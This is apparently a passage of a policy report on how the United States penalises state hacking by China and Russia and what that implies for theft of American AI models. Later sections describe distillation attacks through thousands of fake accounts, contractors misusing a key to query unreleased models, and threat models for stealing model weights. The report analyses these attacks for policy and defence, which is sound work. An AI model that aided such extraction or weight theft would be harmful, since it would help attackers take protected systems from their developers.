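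American officials' reasons for restraint have changed more than the restraint itself. In 2015 they defended their silence partly by saying that American spies would have done the same. In 2025, if the Financial Times was right, officials had decided that the MSS deserved sanctions and held off only because of the trade truce. Trump was still making a version of the older argument after the May 2026 summit.

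### Contractors and the ministries that hire them

Between March 2024 and March 2025, the Treasury sanctioned at least five Chinese companies and five individuals over hacking, but no Chinese ministry. It could have sanctioned one, since Obama's December 2016 order on election interference had sanctioned two Russian intelligence services, the GRU and the FSB. Prosecutors have been somewhat bolder with China, charging the three MSS officers in Hainan and the two MPS officers in the i-Soon case, but not the senior officials who run the ministries.

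The United States has practical reasons to concentrate on contractors. Private companies have registered owners, invoices and employees who may want to travel, so investigators can identify them and sanctions can hurt them. The FBI said the group behind QScan had customers outside the Chinese government, and some of those customers might avoid a company on an American sanctions list. China can also more easily ignore a penalty against a little-known firm in Sichuan than one against its main civilian spy service.

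Contractors are also easy to replace. Dakota Cary, an analyst of Chinese hacking at the security company SentinelOne, told Reuters that the number of Chinese companies offering such services had "exploded" over the previous decade. APT40's front company disbanded, but the MSS had plenty of others to hire. So far, contractors have taken most of the punishment, although the ministries choose many of the targets and receive the stolen data. Penalties would deter the ministries only if they frightened so many contractors that hacking services became scarce or expensive, and the growth of the market suggests that this has not happened.

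## Comparing the cases: whether the target explains the penalty

American officials' reasons for their responses to state hacking are hard to reconcile. They tolerated the theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) because it was espionage, but six years later they punished Russia for espionage. The government's actions may therefore be a better guide than its stated reasons. The table lists 11 intrusions by China and Russia and the year each became public.

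| Case | State | Target | Likely purpose | Time until an official accusation | Penalties | Later example of similar hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse and five other victims, 2014 | China | Companies and a union | Commercial | Four years after a key theft | Charges against five officers | Boyusec, 2015–2016 |
| White House and State Department networks, 2014 | Russia | Agencies | Intelligence | None at the time | None known | SolarWinds |
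| OPM, 2015 | China | Agency | Intelligence | Over four years | None announced | State and Commerce email |
| Yahoo, 2016 | Russia | Company | Intelligence | About six months | Charges; one hacker imprisoned | Phishing by the FSB, 2019–2023 |
| Equifax, 2017 | China | Company | Probably intelligence | Over two years | Charges against four soldiers | Salt Typhoon |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | Agencies and companies | Intelligence | Weeks for Russia, four months for the SVR | Expulsions, sanctions on six companies, debt limits | Emails from a US aid agency's account, 2021 |
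| Exchange servers, 2021 | China | Mostly private organisations | Intelligence | Over four months | None until charges in 2025 | Salt Typhoon |
| State and Commerce email, 2023 | China | Mainly agencies | Intelligence | Over nine months after discovery | None announced | Treasury Department |
| Microsoft executives' email, 2024 | Russia | Company | Intelligence | Immediate, by Microsoft | None in the following months | GRU spying on logistics firms, to 2025 |
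| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | China | Companies | Intelligence | About a month | Sanctions on one contractor | Attack on the Senate, 2026 |
| Treasury Department, 2024 | China | Agency | Intelligence | Within weeks | Sanctions on one hacker, later charges | Attack on the Senate, 2026 |

The FSB and GRU examples in the last column come from the Congressional Research Service's list of officially attributed campaigns. Every row has a later example, so the column cannot show which penalties work, although there might have been more hacking without them. According to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019), the security company CrowdStrike found that state hackers stayed just as active in 2018 despite American indictments. Tremblay writes that China's hacking has also continued despite criminal charges, sanctions and export controls.

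### Four explanations

The penalties might depend on the purpose of the theft, the type of victim, the hacking state's economic leverage, or the scale and visibility of the intrusion. The next table tests each explanation, counting any penalty beyond a public accusation, however small. The Exchange case is marked unclear throughout because its only penalty became public four years later.

| Explanation | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not | Unclear |
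|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only commercial theft brings a penalty | Westinghouse, White House, OPM, State and Commerce, Microsoft | Yahoo, Equifax, SolarWinds, Salt Typhoon, Treasury | Exchange |
| Type of victim | Hacking companies brings a penalty; hacking agencies does not | Westinghouse, White House, OPM, Yahoo, Equifax, State and Commerce, Salt Typhoon | Microsoft, Treasury | SolarWinds, Exchange |
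| Economic leverage | Russia receives penalties; China escapes them | OPM, Yahoo, SolarWinds, State and Commerce | Westinghouse, White House, Equifax, Microsoft, Salt Typhoon, Treasury | Exchange |
| Scale and visibility | Only large, well-known intrusions bring a penalty | White House, Yahoo, Equifax, SolarWinds, Microsoft, Salt Typhoon | OPM, Treasury | Westinghouse, Exchange, State and Commerce |

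The type of victim fits the most cases, and the purpose of the hack fits fewer than officials' statements would suggest. But the tally is crude, because it counts sanctions on one Shanghai hacker the same as the expulsion of ten Russian officials, and reclassifying one or two cases would change the ranking. It also includes only one clear case of commercial theft. Adding others, such as Boyusec's, would raise the scores for purpose and type of victim equally, because the victims of commercial theft are nearly always companies.

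It is more informative to compare pairs of cases that were alike in most ways but brought different penalties.

### China in the summer of 2015

The Obama administration threatened sanctions over Chinese commercial theft while refusing to accuse China of the OPM breach. China had the same leverage in both cases, and the OPM breach was enormous and widely known, so neither leverage nor scale explains the difference.

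The threat of sanctions seems to have had some effect even before the two presidents met. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* reports that immediately before Xi's visit, China arrested some hackers on a list the United States had supplied, and calls this an obvious response to the threat.

The commercial thefts and the OPM breach differed in both purpose and victim, so comparing them does not show which mattered more to the penalty. The 2015 theft of personal data from the health insurer Anthem, which researchers linked to the Chinese state, helps separate the two. Like the OPM data, Anthem's data would have been useful to a spy service, but Anthem is a company.

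Prosecutors charged no one over the OPM or Anthem breach in 2015. They charged a Chinese citizen over Anthem in 2019 and four Chinese soldiers over Equifax in 2020, but have never charged anyone over OPM. The lack of charges in 2015 therefore fits the explanation that penalties depend on a hack's purpose, while the later charges fit the explanation that they depend on whether the victim was a company or a government agency.

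The difference does not mean prosecutors cared more about companies. OPM kept very poor logs, which may have left prosecutors with little evidence to show a jury. The Anthem charges were also diplomatically easier to bring, because prosecutors did not publicly allege that the Chinese government was involved.

### Spying on agencies by Russia and China

The OPM breach and the SolarWinds intrusions were both espionage against federal agencies, yet the United States announced no penalty for the first and a large package for the second. One difference is that Russia could do much less damage to the American economy than China could.

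However, Russia's weaker leverage did not guarantee a penalty. The Obama administration did not publicly accuse Russia over the 2014 White House and State Department intrusions. A change of president did not guarantee a penalty either. Biden punished Russia in 2021 but announced no penalty when Chinese hackers stole email from the State and Commerce departments in 2023.

Unlike those three intrusions, SolarWinds burdened thousands of private organisations, and Biden's penalties for it also covered election interference. Either difference could have decided whether he imposed penalties.

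The Exchange hacks are a better comparison with SolarWinds than the OPM breach is. The two campaigns came to light within three months of each other, and both left many private organisations with repair costs. Yet Biden punished Russia in April 2021 and imposed no penalty on China over Exchange that July. China's economic leverage is the most convincing explanation, although the penalties on Russia might have been lighter without its election interference.

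Other evidence supports this explanation. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the United States had hesitated to build a strong sanctions programme against China for fear of harming relations and the world economy. Smaller countries have even more reason to be careful. Just Security reports that the Philippines did not officially accuse China, its largest trading partner, after hackers backed by Beijing stole sensitive military data from the Philippine government.

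But leverage does not protect every Chinese target. Chinese people and organisations were the largest group added to the Treasury's main sanctions list in 2025 (CNAS, 2026). The European Union, which also trades heavily with China, sanctioned two Chinese citizens and a company in July 2020 over Cloud Hopper, the campaign behind the APT10 charges. The US Treasury had reportedly blocked sanctions over the same campaign. The United States has also imposed very large tariffs on China, partly over commercial theft. Leverage seems to deter governments from penalties that they expect China to answer with something worse, but they can still punish individuals and small firms.

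### Salt Typhoon and the Ministry of State Security

The Treasury sanctioned one contractor over Salt Typhoon but not the Ministry of State Security (MSS). This suggests that hacking companies does not reliably bring heavy penalties, because Salt Typhoon would otherwise have brought some of the heaviest.

The lack of sanctions on the MSS is weak evidence of leverage on its own, because the Treasury did not add the SVR to its sanctions list over SolarWinds either. The stronger evidence is the Financial Times report that officials had planned to sanction the MSS but stopped to protect a trade truce. The hacking's purpose and victims were the same before and after the truce, so neither explains why officials changed their minds.

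Salt Typhoon was ordinary espionage under the purpose rule, so it should have brought no penalty. The contractor sanctions are easier to explain by the campaign's scale and the cost of repairs, both of which the Treasury emphasised.

Scale can also affect the response through public opinion. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory, Part II* describes survey research in which Americans' support for harsher retaliation rose with the severity of an attack and depended less on whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military. If politicians respond to such opinions, a very damaging theft from an agency could bring heavy penalties too, though the OPM breach shows that it does not always do so.

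None of the four explanations accounts for every case. The type of victim seems to affect whether prosecutors bring charges, while the hacking state's leverage limits how severe the other penalties are. The purpose of the hack mattered a great deal in 2015 but has mattered less since SolarWinds. The target therefore explains part of the difference, but the government has recently punished spying on agencies when doing so had little downside for the United States.

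### What larger datasets show

*Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* (Machtiger, 2022) has the most useful count of responses by type of victim. It covers 15 indictments that explicitly accused foreign states' employees or contractors of hacking. Fourteen involved private American victims and six involved American government bodies; five involved both.

Machtiger also classified the indictments by the hackers' goals. Ten of the 15 involved traditional espionage, but nine of those also involved another goal, such as commercial theft or election interference. The exception was a 2019 indictment of four Iranians who targeted the former colleagues of an American counterintelligence agent accused of spying for Iran. It was also the only indictment without a private American victim.

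Before 2022, the United States hardly ever brought public charges over espionage that affected only the government. That fits both the purpose rule and the victim explanation, because the two overlap almost completely. Machtiger's method adds to the overlap by counting any theft of information with possible commercial value as economic espionage. The Equifax hack, for example, counts as both economic and traditional espionage. Machtiger classified the cases alone, without a second person to check them.

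The six indictments with government victims do not show that agencies received much protection. In one, Chinese hackers had only done minor reconnaissance of an Energy Department site, which prosecutors probably mentioned to justify bringing the case in their district. Three of the six were against Iranians, two against Chinese hackers and one against North Koreans. Iran's weak economic leverage may have made the Iranian cases easier to bring, but Russia also had limited leverage and none of the six was against Russians.

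Machtiger compares the indictments with the Cyber Operations Tracker, a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The tracker listed 155 suspected state operations affecting American targets between 2005 and 2020. These figures allow a rough comparison by country.

| Country | Suspected operations | Indictments | Indictments per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 71 | 5 | 7 |
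| Iran | 32 | 4 | 13 |
| Russia | 29 | 4 | 14 |
| North Korea | 13 | 2 | 15 |

China's rate is about half that of the others, which would fit the leverage explanation. But with so few indictments, chance could easily produce this gap. One indictment can also cover many operations, and one of the five Chinese cases dates from 2021, after the period the tracker figures cover.

Machtiger does not divide the 155 operations by type of victim, so we cannot tell from them whether hacking a company is more likely to lead to charges than hacking a government agency. Nearly all the indictments involved companies, but that would be unsurprising if nearly all the operations did too.

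Hinck and Maurer's 24 cases provide another check on the purpose rule. Only eight concerned the theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property. Most of the rest involved election interference, extortion or attacks that disrupted computers. Prosecutors therefore punished more than commercial theft, but they seldom punished quiet spying. Hinck and Maurer suggest that the OPM breach was not prosecuted partly because the hackers had not published the stolen data.

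Research on sanctions suggests the same. In *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, Rusinova and Martynova (2023) found at least 20 occasions between 2015 and 2022 when governments imposed sanctions after suspected state hacking. They say that sanctions do not usually follow espionage and give the EU's response to Cloud Hopper as the only exception, although their list includes the American sanctions over SolarWinds. They studied only cases that led to sanctions, so they cannot show how these differ from cases that did not.

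Other studies compare countries more than victims. *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) uses case studies of North Korea, Russia, Iran and China, and traces American cyber sanctions to the destructive attack on Sony. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, found that the United States had sanctioned or indicted more than 190 people and organisations over hacking since 2013, and had treated the same four countries inconsistently. However, FDD did not separate hackers working on a government's orders from those acting independently.

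A much larger database could support a better test by letting researchers compare responses to the hacking of companies and of government agencies. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European research project, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. SWP's *Cyber Incident Dashboard* (2023) uses EuRepoC data to show which sectors hackers attacked, how long it took to identify them, and how many political and legal responses followed.

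The comparison would still need care. Under EuRepoC's *Codebook* (2023), an attack on a political target can qualify whether or not it becomes a political issue, but an attack on an ordinary company by unknown hackers qualifies only if it does. The company cases in the database are therefore more likely to be ones that governments noticed, which could exaggerate how often governments respond to such attacks. The rules also changed in March 2023, when, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2023), the project began recording all attacks on critical infrastructure, whoever carried them out, and its monthly totals rose sharply.

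### Missing cases and hidden penalties

The 11 cases are all famous, and all involve China or Russia, although Iran and North Korea account for 29% of the operations in the tracker. The selection probably also overrepresents intrusions that led to penalties, because charges and sanctions attract publicity and produce detailed public records.

Official lists have a similar bias. The Congressional Research Service lists only campaigns that the government has publicly attributed with some supporting detail. It has no separate entry for the thefts of State and Commerce email, Microsoft executives' email or Treasury documents, and the government announced no penalty for the first two. It does include a Russian campaign that stole weapons research from American defence contractors from 2020 to 2022. The official response it cites is a technical warning, which suggests that hacking a company for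 military secrets may bring only a mild response.

Penalties are hard to count too, because the SolarWinds package and the tariffs on China were also responses to other disputes. Some responses may never become public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Developing a Proportionate Response to a Cyber Incident* predicts that governments will carry out most retaliatory hacking secretly, because an open operation could prevent them from using the same method again. If the United States secretly retaliated for the OPM breach, the comparison with commercial theft would look quite different.

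Many intrusions also remain secret. An agency that discovers a spy in its network may prefer to watch the spy quietly, as OPM did with its first intruder, and the government cannot publicly punish an intrusion without disclosing it. If agencies keep more intrusions secret than companies do, the share of agency intrusions that are publicly punished is even lower than the known cases suggest.

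## What copying AI models from American companies has cost so far

The United States has seriously penalised only one kind of copying from its AI companies, the theft of secrets by an employee. It has responded to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, with accusations and threats. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has broken into a leading American AI company and stolen model weights, so it is still unknown how the United States would respond to such a theft.

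| Act | What the copier gets | Main public example | Penalties by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | Whatever the employee can reach | Linwei Ding's theft from Google | A conviction, and sanctions on five Chinese entities |
| Distillation | A model that imitates some of the original's abilities | Fake accounts on Anthropic's service | Public accusations |
| Theft of weights by intrusion | The model itself | None confirmed | None |

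### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer in California who worked on the supercomputers that Google uses to train and run its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account. Prosecutors said he pasted it into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would have helped a competitor build a similar supercomputer but did not include any model weights.

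While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. Police arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors first charged him with trade-secret theft and added economic espionage in February 2025. They cited his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai as evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. In the application, he wrote about helping China reach international standards in computing power. Prosecutors did not have to show that any Chinese agency had asked him to steal.

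In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven for each offence. This time the United States also penalised organisations in China, sanctioning five of them in October 2026 over the same theft.

This is a heavier response than most of the hacking cases received, but mainly because Ding lived within reach of the police.

### How distillation became a government matter

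Distillation is a standard technique that developers, including American ones, use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Around the same time, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that people connected with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had bypassed OpenAI's access limits to collect outputs for training.

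The White House made its own accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, described "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American models and said the administration would coordinate with American companies against them (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026)). The memo made foreign distillation a national security matter, but its only penalty was the public accusation.

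Six days later two House committees opened an investigation into Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of developers whose models concerned the committees.

### Threats and what came of them

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat on 21 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and whose weights anyone could download. Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine such models for signs of stolen intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

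In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing China-based AI companies of distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The next day Anthropic accused laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying, in a report on the misuse of its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

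No sanctions followed. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, despite two months of speculation that it would. The department does not appear to have done so by early December either.

| Measure in 2026 | Status by early December | Effect on companies accused of distillation |
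|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, April | Issued | Public accusation |
| Treasury sanctions, July | Threatened | None |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September | Issued | Public accusation |
| Entity List entries over distillation | Discussed | None |
| Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act | Approved by a House committee, not law | None yet |
| Bill for federal guidance on distillation, October | Proposed | None; it concerns defence |
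| Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips, November | Issued | Real, but not a penalty for copying |
| House report, November | Recommendations only | None yet |

The chip rule is the only measure in the table that directly restricts what Chinese developers can do. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips over the internet. The House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) presented it as closing a gap in export controls. The rule may well hurt the companies accused of distillation, but it gives them no reason to stop copying, because it applies equally to Chinese AI firms that copied nothing.

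The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, which SiliconANGLE overlooked when it wrote that sanctions would be the first American measure aimed directly at Chinese model makers. Zhipu's later progress suggests that listing other Chinese model makers would not cripple them. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could write complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, according to the two House committees' joint report.

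### Bills and proposals

The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which some accounts call the Model Theft Act, would use export controls and sanctions to make distillation more expensive for foreign companies. 虎嗅网 wrote on 10 July that the House had passed it, but this may overstate its progress. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report published almost three weeks later, mentioned only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it unopposed. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to pass the act and put the companies involved on the Entity List.

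Critics quoted by 何 think the bill's definition of distillation is too broad because it relies heavily on whether a user broke a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would prefer a test based on both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying. They also object to a planned public list of offenders, because it could rest on AI companies' own accusations. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each entry, which is reasonable because the accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

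A bipartisan bill from October would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

On 20 November the two House committees published their findings, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities taken from American models. Their recommendations include about a page under the title "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", compared with five pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Most of the proposals listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) would affect who uses Chinese models. They include an American programme to build open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. Chinese developers would lose some customers under such a ban whether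 or not they had copied anything.

### Why nobody has paid for distillation

If the old American rule decided who gets punished, distillation should bring penalties quickly, because companies do it to compete with other companies and officials have publicly called it theft. So far, the accused companies have suffered only damage to their reputations, and there are several likely reasons for this.

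虎嗅网 notes that American prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad, and that a trade-secret case would require proof that particular outputs produced a rival's particular abilities. A company would also struggle to argue that its model's answers are secret when it sells them to any paying customer. These obstacles make many convictions unlikely, but they do not explain the lack of sanctions. The government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company is acting against American interests to add it to the Entity List. The Treasury could probably argue that logging in through thousands of fraudulent accounts is unauthorised access under the amended cyber sanctions order, so Bessent was probably right that he had the power to impose sanctions.

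Sanctions could also hurt American businesses. The House investigation looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Blocking sanctions on a developer would cut such companies off from it, but would not recall weights people had already downloaded. The trade truce with China is another plausible obstacle to sanctions, although no official has publicly given it as the reason.

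American developers have meanwhile made distillation harder. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that could expose more of a model's reasoning. The company had already begun to hide some of that reasoning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, says that a smaller model rewrites many of the remarks Claude makes between steps of a task, so copiers collect only a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them.

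### Break-ins without stolen weights

The publicly known security failures at American AI companies have been much less serious than the theft of a leading model's weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

A more serious lapse came in April 2026, when people working for Anthropic's data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and reported that nobody had accessed weights or customer data. The intruders could question the model only until the key stopped working, whereas someone who had copied the weights could have kept running it indefinitely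 and removed its safeguards.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A state that had stolen weights would have good reason to hide it, and the company might not notice or might prefer not to disclose it. AI companies seem to take the danger seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA to counter foreign spies.

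### What the security reviews found

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. RAND is a research institute with long ties to the American national security establishment. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
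|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and ordinary insiders: roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by states with strong hacking services |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations: roughly 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion, helped by the state's spies and intercepted communications |

A company at level 3 could still stop a careless or half-hearted attempt by a state. But the weights of the best American models would surely be a high priority for a foreign intelligence service, so level 5 is the more relevant standard. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that even level 3 would be "well below what you need" against China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

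Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since outsiders cannot see every control, but it has little effect on the broader conclusion. In its own August report, Anthropic had already called skilled insiders and state hackers with previously unknown attack methods "out of scope" for its safeguards. It also wrote there that no leading developer could stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to become able to do so. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

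The August report describes ten controls on Anthropic's weights. One requires two people to approve access. Another limits how fast data can leave the network, so a thief would need a long time to send out the weights, which are very large files.

Stronger protection would slow the companies down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, check suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, who had defended the SolarWinds response as Biden's cyber adviser, said the companies could do much more and should "be required to".

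Curbing distillation could make this problem worse. Anthropic's August report warns that stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies check customers more carefully and make outputs less useful for training. A Chinese developer that can cheaply copy much of a model's ability through fake accounts has less need for a spy service's help. If that route closes, the weights become the obvious target, and the companies cannot yet reliably stop a determined state from stealing them.

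## Whether state custody of model weights would make their theft costlier

Since August 2025, scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have been able to use OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a classified government supercomputer. That January, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported an agreement for OpenAI and Microsoft to install the model at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In May, OpenAI staff brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Venado has no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos shares it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and planned to use it to study how plutonium ages, among other things (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

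The case shows that one organisation can own a model's weights while another stores them and controls their use. OpenAI made o3 and presumably still owns it, but the copy on Venado is state-held because it is on a government machine. The machine is at a site that a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

In most government use of AI, the developer keeps the model weights. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that in August 2026 OpenAI offered federal agencies its GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, its own online service. Agencies could use the models, but the weights stayed with the company.

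| Arrangement | Owner of the weights | Location | Who controls their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise for agencies | OpenAI | Systems OpenAI runs or rents | OpenAI, within its contracts |
| o3 on Venado | Presumably OpenAI | A government supercomputer | The laboratories |
| A government-run AI project | The government | Government sites | The government |

The United States has no publicly known project like the one in the bottom row. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought the Apollo programme would be a better model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure such a project, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists.

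The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, relies heavily on private companies, although the White House compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The companies are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The government can also influence models it does not hold. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their newest models after the Trump administration reviewed them for cybersecurity risks (Texas Guardian, *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*).

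### How custody could deter theft

A foreign government has good reason to doubt that the US government would treat the theft of a company's model weights as an attack on the country. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that private companies hold most of the leading AI systems and that the government has made no clear commitment to protect them. A foreign state might therefore reasonably consider the risk of stealing weights acceptable. If the government held the weights, their theft would be an attack on a national security asset, and a US threat to retaliate would be more credible.

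CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* makes a stronger version of this argument about the nuclear laboratories. Hackers who broke into one of them to steal a company's AI secrets might appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The United States might then retaliate quickly over an intrusion it would otherwise answer mildly or ignore. A spy service that understood this would have to weigh the risk of a much heavier penalty before breaking in.

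The Energy Department's experience gives this argument little support so far. The SVR got into the department's networks during the SolarWinds campaign, and the department was also among the victims of the Chinese group behind QScan. Nothing public suggests that the department's responsibility for nuclear weapons made the US response to either intrusion harsher. But there is no public sign that either group reached classified weapons systems, so the United States might react very differently to an intrusion into Venado.

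Custody would also let the government use harsher secrecy laws, although no court has applied these to model weights. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which rules out most companies' weights. If the government took control of the weights and classified them, anyone who gave them to a foreign state could face life in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with a maximum of 15 years for economic espionage.

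Longer sentences under state custody would be most likely to deter insiders, such as an engineer with access to the weights who, like Linwei Ding, lives within reach of the police. They would mean little to a hacker in Shanghai whom American police cannot arrest.

### How custody could make theft cheaper

The main argument against relying on state custody is that it could turn the theft into ordinary espionage, which American officials expect and often tolerate. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the same commission, Lohn (2026) recalled the hope in 2015 that China would limit its hacking to targets the United States considers legitimate. Lohn was unsure whether the personnel records stolen from OPM were a legitimate target, but a classified model that helps maintain nuclear weapons surely would be.

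Other states would also feel more entitled to attack a government project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) predicts that rivals would feel justified in almost any effort to infiltrate or disrupt one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to begin with espionage if they fear that a rival will use AI to dominate them. They might then secretly sabotage the rival's project, for example by tampering with its weights, and in dire circumstances threaten or attack it openly. State custody could therefore expose weights to sabotage or open attack as well as theft.

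The United States would almost certainly try to steal the weights of a Chinese government project. The executive order that forbids spying to benefit American companies would not stop it, because the purpose would be national security. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, would have taken the Chinese equivalent of OPM's files, and another director is unlikely to be more reluctant to take a Chinese military model.

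Secrecy would also make a public accusation less likely. When Russian hackers stole Microsoft executives' email, Microsoft disclosed the theft within a week of detecting it. If hackers stole weights from a classified system, the government would decide whether to disclose the theft. An announcement might reveal what the system was for, how the hackers got in and how investigators identified them. Officials said they did not accuse China over the OPM breach partly because doing so might have revealed how investigators identified the hackers. Gekker and colleagues write that the government can usually identify the state behind a major intrusion but finds it harder to prove its case in public.

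The government could still punish the thief quietly, through a private protest or a covert operation. That might deter the same state from trying again, but other states would not learn from it.

CSIS also acknowledges that as the laboratories become harder to break into, hackers have more reason to attack the companies and universities that work with them. This is a serious problem for o3, because OpenAI was also running the model on other systems for its ordinary customers. A spy service afraid to break into a nuclear laboratory could have tried to steal the same weights from OpenAI. Custody therefore protects a model only if the government holds every copy or makes sure the others are just as secure.

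### A worked example

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple calculation helps to compare them. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that a foreign state judges an attempted theft by its expected gain:

expected gain = sV − pC

Here s is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the thief, p is the chance that the United States imposes a penalty, and C is the cost of that penalty to the thief. Let V be $5 billion. To impose a penalty, the United States must detect the theft, accuse the state responsible and then decide to punish it.

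| Holder | Detected | Accused, if detected | Penalised, if accused | Chance of a penalty (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| State | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The figures for state-held weights are lower because of secrecy and the tolerance of espionage. The penalty for stealing state-held weights would therefore have to be just over 2.6 times as large (0.21 ÷ 0.08) to deter a thief equally. For example, a threatened penalty of $1 billion for stealing a company's weights would deter as much as one of about $2.6 billion for stealing the government's.

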